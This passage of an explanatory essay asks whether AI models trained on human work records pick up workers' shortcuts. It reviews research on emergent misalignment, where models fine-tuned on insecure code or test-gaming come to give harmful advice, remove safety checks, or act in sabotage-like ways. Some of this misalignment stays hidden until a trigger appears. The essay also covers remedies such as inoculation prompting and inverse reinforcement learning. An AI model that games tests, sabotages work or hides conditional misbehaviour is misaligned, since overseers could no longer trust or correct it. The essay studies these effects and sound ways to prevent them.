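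GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, so whatever shortcuts were in the programmers' code it learned from didn't make it cheat often on these tasks. The tracker gives no rate for people, though. Programmers with a deadline might cheat more or less often on the same tasks, so the figures can't show which of these models, if any, take shortcuts more often than the people whose code they learned from.

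## Whether a copied shortcut spreads, and how to keep the incentive out

A coding model that has learned from programmers to cheat on tests might also cut corners in work unrelated to code. It would then cut corners in more kinds of work than the programmers did, even if it cheated on tests no more often than they did. Behavioural cloning doesn't rule this out, because recordings of the programmers' work constrain the model only in situations that resemble the recorded ones.

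### From insecure code to harmful advice

In 2025 Betley and others discovered an extreme case, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI chatbot, by training it a little further on a narrow set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for ordinary Python code and the reply contained a security flaw, with no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

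How often the model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original researchers had selected for their interesting results. It did so 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Betley and others also trained two control models. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned. Since the insecure code was the same, the legitimate reason in the second model's examples must have prevented the misalignment.

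An unstated incentive is a missing reason of this kind. A support agent recorded hanging up on a confused customer could be racing a timer or could simply not care about customers. A model that learned the second explanation might treat customers carelessly in tasks that weren't in the recordings. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments used workplace recordings.

Having users give an innocent reason for their requests, as in the control, reduces the spread of misalignment but may not prevent it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a newer model, on the control's data. It gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the person asking claimed to be preparing material for a class. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% in the same test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dickson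 in which models trained with the innocent reason were significantly more misaligned than models without this training.

### Training on harmless cheating

Gaming a metric is closer to what workplace incentives lead people to do. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Taylor and others, who fine-tuned models on many low-stakes examples of such gaming. The models then gamed measures they had not seen in training, and in some cases also behaved harmfully in unrelated ways. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the effect was weak or absent in two smaller open models.

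Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a narrower spread in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial solutions that cheated on programming tests. They also examined a reasoning model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning and was cheating about 80% of the time by the end of training. Both models scored 0% on the study's main measure, which counts malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. But both were more likely than models trained without cheating to answer confidently when a question required a tool they didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal.

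Results from reinforcement learning conflict on whether learned cheating spreads to other behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and others, in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks then showed broad misalignment and behaviour resembling sabotage in some tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned particular cheats and sometimes found new ones, but otherwise changed very little.

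### Which models are affected, and why

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so in both training runs, and three others in one run. The two were the only instruction-tuned open models they tested with more than 200 billion parameters.

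In the seven runs that produced misalignment, it also appeared late, after the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. In five of those runs, stopping training early would have avoided the misalignment and still taught the models at least 90% of the task. A company could use this method only if it tested for the right kind of misbehaviour during training.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. On this account, insecure code brings out a character the model had already learned from its original training text. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment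 Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, suggest that training might favour a general change because it fits the examples with a lower loss than misbehaving only in the narrow task, and is more stable when the model is disturbed.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, which supports this explanation, though they caution that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. But Wang and colleagues got similar misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open because the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data.

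If copied shortcuts spread because the model takes on a character, a worker's shortcut should spread most when it looks like something a bad person would do. A doctor's overcautious scan doesn't look like that, and most hurried code probably doesn't either.

### Records that mix shortcuts with sound work

Researchers built these datasets to show bad conduct, and most contain only bad examples. Ordinary work records contain a lot of sound work and some shortcuts, and the people who took those shortcuts were rarely malicious.

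The closest test used real human mistakes. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 flawed functions from public software projects and, separately, on about 5,000 poor answers to maths questions. Among models that still wrote coherently, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic-persona pattern was barely active. Training on flawed human work produced only slightly more misalignment than training on sound human work, and not consistently.

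This is the best evidence that copying ordinary bad work doesn't give a model a bad character. However, the models often became incoherent after only 5 to 10 training steps, so those that passed the coherence check may have learned little from the data. The evaluation also measured malice, so it wouldn't have detected that a model had become careless.

Experiments that mix good and bad examples are less reassuring. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the code was insecure, or once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked general questions, either plainly or with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text.

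| Model | Misaligned answers to plain questions, for mixtures up to 90% insecure code | With the Python instruction, 20% insecure code | With the Python instruction, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The sound examples hid the misalignment without removing it. In this experiment the conversations looked nothing like the code, so a model could learn to behave differently in the two settings. But sound examples also hid the misalignment when all the examples were recipes and only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A company that tested its copy only with general questions could miss problems that appear when the copy does the work it learned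 from.

More training on good examples afterwards has a similar limitation. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment on their usual test with 120 examples of secure code. But after Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 helpful conversations, the Python instruction still produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, compared with zero for the untrained model.

A habit that was harmless where it was learned can also do harm when it spreads. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were trained on behaviour appropriate in one setting, then tested where the same behaviour was wrong. On questions of gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Similarly, a support agent's brisk manner might suit password resets but not a customer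 reporting fraud.

Checking examples one at a time can't catch this kind of problem. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed more generally that training data can pass screening and still misalign a model.

### Naming the motive during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the training examples but adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then omits that instruction once the model is in use. Two teams published the method in October 2025.

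In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrated the method by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They attribute this to the instruction making the Spanish less surprising. If it raises the probability of a Spanish reply from 1% to 90%, for example, the loss from that choice falls from 4.6 to 0.1, so training then does little to change the model's general choice of language.

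The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from both insecure code and metric gaming, but the models still wrote insecure code or gamed metrics without it. A general instruction like this therefore limits how far a shortcut spreads but doesn't remove the shortcut.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on programming solutions that passed the one visible test by writing the expected answer into the code. During training, they told the model to write code that worked only on that test. After training, the model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same solutions without the instruction. When half the training solutions were honest, which is closer to ordinary work records, every instruction they tried left the model better at solving problems than it had been before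 training.

The method also did not significantly reduce performance on the main tasks when the data contained no shortcuts. A company might therefore be able to add the instruction to every record without working out which ones the incentive affected. However, one model became worse at following instructions in general.

An instruction's wording matters a great deal. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions that brought out the behaviour before training generally worked better, but *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many instructions fail to do this, possibly because chatbots refuse harmful requests.

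The instruction can also trigger bad behaviour when it is repeated after training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculating instruction. When they later repeated the instruction, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the false training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In another experiment, even instructions with the opposite meaning brought back the behaviour the training was meant to suppress. In a reinforcement-learning test in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the method only partly suppressed cheating and eliminated most of the gain in accuracy.

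A company can use inoculation only against tacit incentives it knows about. It could write "finish within seven minutes" above every timed call, but it couldn't name a fear of dismissal that it hadn't noticed.

### Recording the incentive as an input

A company that knows which workers had an incentive could instead record it as part of the situation. Let $z$ be 1 if a loan officer was on volume pay and 0 if the officer was on salary. The copy learns

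$$\pi(a \mid s, z)$$

and the bank sets $z = 0$ whenever it uses the copy. If officers approve 60% of a certain kind of file with the bonus and 45% without it, a well-calibrated copy that samples its decisions will approve 45%.

This requires recordings of officers with and without the bonus. If every officer had the bonus, $z$ is always 1 and the data don't determine what the copy does when $z$ is 0. The officers who had the bonus must also be comparable to those who didn't. If the bank paid it only at branches with safer borrowers, and the files didn't show that, setting $z$ to 0 would remove the effect of the safer borrowers along with the effect of the bonus.

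Weeks without a bonus are also an imperfect substitute for no bonus scheme, since officers may hold back approvals until a week when they count toward the bonus. A company with no suitable comparison could suspend the incentive for a random group of workers. It would accept a short-term loss in exchange for better data, as a hiring algorithm does when it explores.

In the closest experiment, another by Wichers and colleagues, they trained a model to score restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned the ambiance had a high score. Telling the model during training to score such reviews higher, then dropping the instruction afterward, recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern. Every training example contained the instruction, so the data included no equivalent of $z = 0$. The model presumably relied on what it had already learned about reviews. A copy trained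 from scratch on a bank's files would have no earlier training to rely on, and even a language model may have learned little about how that bank's officers would lend if they were on salary.

### Inferring the goal behind the actions

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a person's goal, then trains a model to pursue it. Because the model can look for better ways to reach the goal, it doesn't have to repeat the person's mistakes. But workers who are paid a bonus are partly aiming for the bonus, so the estimated goal may include it.

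The method needs a model of how people turn goals into actions. A common assumption is that people choose better actions more often, but not always. Suppose an officer values approving a file at $v$ compared with refusing it, and the bonus adds $b$. Measured in units that reflect how consistently the officer chooses, the probability of approval is

$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v+b)}}$$

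If officers approve 60% of files, an analyst can infer that $v + b$ is about 0.41, but not how much of it comes from the bonus. On salary they approve 45%, so $v = -0.20$ and $b = 0.61$. Without the records from salaried officers, the analyst has to guess $b$. The table shows what a model pursuing the inferred goal would then do.

| Analyst's guess for $b$ | Inferred $v$ | Decision on every such file |
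|---|---|---|
| 0 (bonus ignored) | 0.41 | Approve |
| 0.40 | 0.01 | Approve |
| 0.50 | −0.09 | Refuse |
| 0.61 (correct) | −0.20 | Refuse |

If an analyst infers the officers' goal but ignores the bonus, the resulting model approves all the files, although officers with the bonus approved only 60%. Inferring the goal can therefore amplify the incentive as much as always taking the most likely action does. The model also approves all the files if the analyst guesses 0.40 for the bonus's effect, even though that guess accounts for two-thirds of it.

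Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether software could learn people's biases, such as short-sightedness, from demonstrations instead of having an analyst assume them. Learning the bias could give a better estimate of the person's goal than assuming the wrong bias. But to make the bias learnable, they had to replace an exact planning method with an approximate one, which lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. They concluded that software still needs to start with some knowledge of human biases.

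How accurate does the assumed model of people have to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in it can produce a very large error in the inferred goal. The proof relies on people who deviate at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they showed that the expected error is limited by

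$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \leq \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the numbers that describe the true and inferred goals, $\pi^*$ is how people really act, and $\tilde\pi$ is how the analyst assumes they act. The limit averages the KL distance between $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ over the situations people encounter. The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the goal. The condition is roughly that making an option more valuable never makes people less inclined to choose it. In simulations and a game with human players, small errors in the assumed model did not lead to large errors in the inferred goal.

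The result limits the error in the estimated goal but doesn't limit the error in the decisions based on it. The analyst who guesses 0.40 would expect officers with the true goal to approve 55% of files instead of 60%. That mistake is small, but it reverses every decision because the files are borderline. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments magnify small disagreements about the goal.

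### Revising the demonstrations

Counterfactual behaviour cloning stays closer to ordinary cloning. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, designed it for robots that learn from clumsy teachers. They treat each recorded action as the intended action plus an error:

$$a = a^* + \epsilon$$

Training looks for a policy that acts consistently while keeping each action within a distance $\Delta$ of the recorded one. A larger $\Delta$ gives simpler behaviour that may differ more from the recordings. In experiments that included an air-hockey task and drew on 20 human teachers, robots trained this way generally performed better than those trained with existing methods.

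The method can remove errors that vary between workers, but it cannot detect an error they all share. Suppose three timed support agents spend six, seven and eight minutes on a problem that needs nine. With $\Delta$ set to one minute, seven minutes is the only length within $\Delta$ of all three recordings, so the copy learns the timer's target more precisely than the agents followed it. With $\Delta$ set to three minutes, every length from five to nine minutes qualifies, but the recordings provide no basis for choosing nine over five.

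Sagheb and Losey recommend the method when teachers share an intention, but workers under different incentives may not share one. If half the agents had no timer and took nine minutes per call while the rest took seven, a $\Delta$ of one minute would lead the model to eight-minute calls. It would then keep half of the timer's two-minute effect on the agents who had one.
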